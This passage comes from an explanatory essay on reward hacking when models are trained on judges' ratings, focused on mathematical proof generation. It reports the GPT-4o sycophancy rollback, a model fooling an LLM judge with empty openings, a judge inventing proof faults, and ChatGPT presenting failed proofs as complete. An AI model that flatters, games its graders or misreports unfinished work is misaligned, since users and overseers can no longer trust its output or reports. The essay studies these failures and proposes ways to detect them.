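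Later cases are closer to how companies train models today. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o that had made the model excessively flattering. The company's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which had probably weakened the signal that kept flattery in check. *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (Yulai Zhao and colleagues, 2025) describes a failure in training on problems with known answers, where a language model judged whether each response matched the reference answer. The model being trained ended up producing little more than openings such as "Thought process:", because the judge often marked them correct.

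Developers also train systems on another model's judgements of whole proofs. For *DeepSeekMath-V2* (2025), Zhihong Shao and colleagues trained a model to predict experts' scores for proofs, and then trained a proof-writing model to earn high scores from it. The judging model could earn full marks by giving a faulty proof the right score while inventing the faults, so they added another model to check its criticisms. Developers could use the same method with ratings of significance, but gaming would be much harder to detect. An invented fault can be checked against the proof, whereas a dull theorem with an exciting introduction may contain no false statement.

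A prompt might encourage similar behaviour without any training. For First Proof, OpenAI instructed ChatGPT to "not return until a complete proof is achieved". ChatGPT then presented its failed attempts at Problems 4 and 5 as complete proofs, whereas ProofCouncil, which uses its own set-up, reported that it had not finished Problem 4. Two examples can't show that the prompt was responsible. First Proof later decided to give wrong answers negative scores, which at least penalises presenting a failed attempt as a proof.

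Developers who train on ratings can regularly have new experts rate some of the generator's recent papers, and stop training when the learned judge's scores keep rising but the experts' don't. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton used a larger model in place of people and found that the learned judge's score kept rising as training continued, while the larger model's score rose and then fell.

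Fresh ratings from new experts help only while those experts are not fooled. If developers add the ratings to the training data, the generator can learn what misleads the new experts too, so developers should keep some ratings out of training entirely. Rating papers again after a delay would give better evidence, since by then other mathematicians may have used the theorems or found them empty. But a training run takes weeks, and mathematicians may not find the first important use of a theorem for years.
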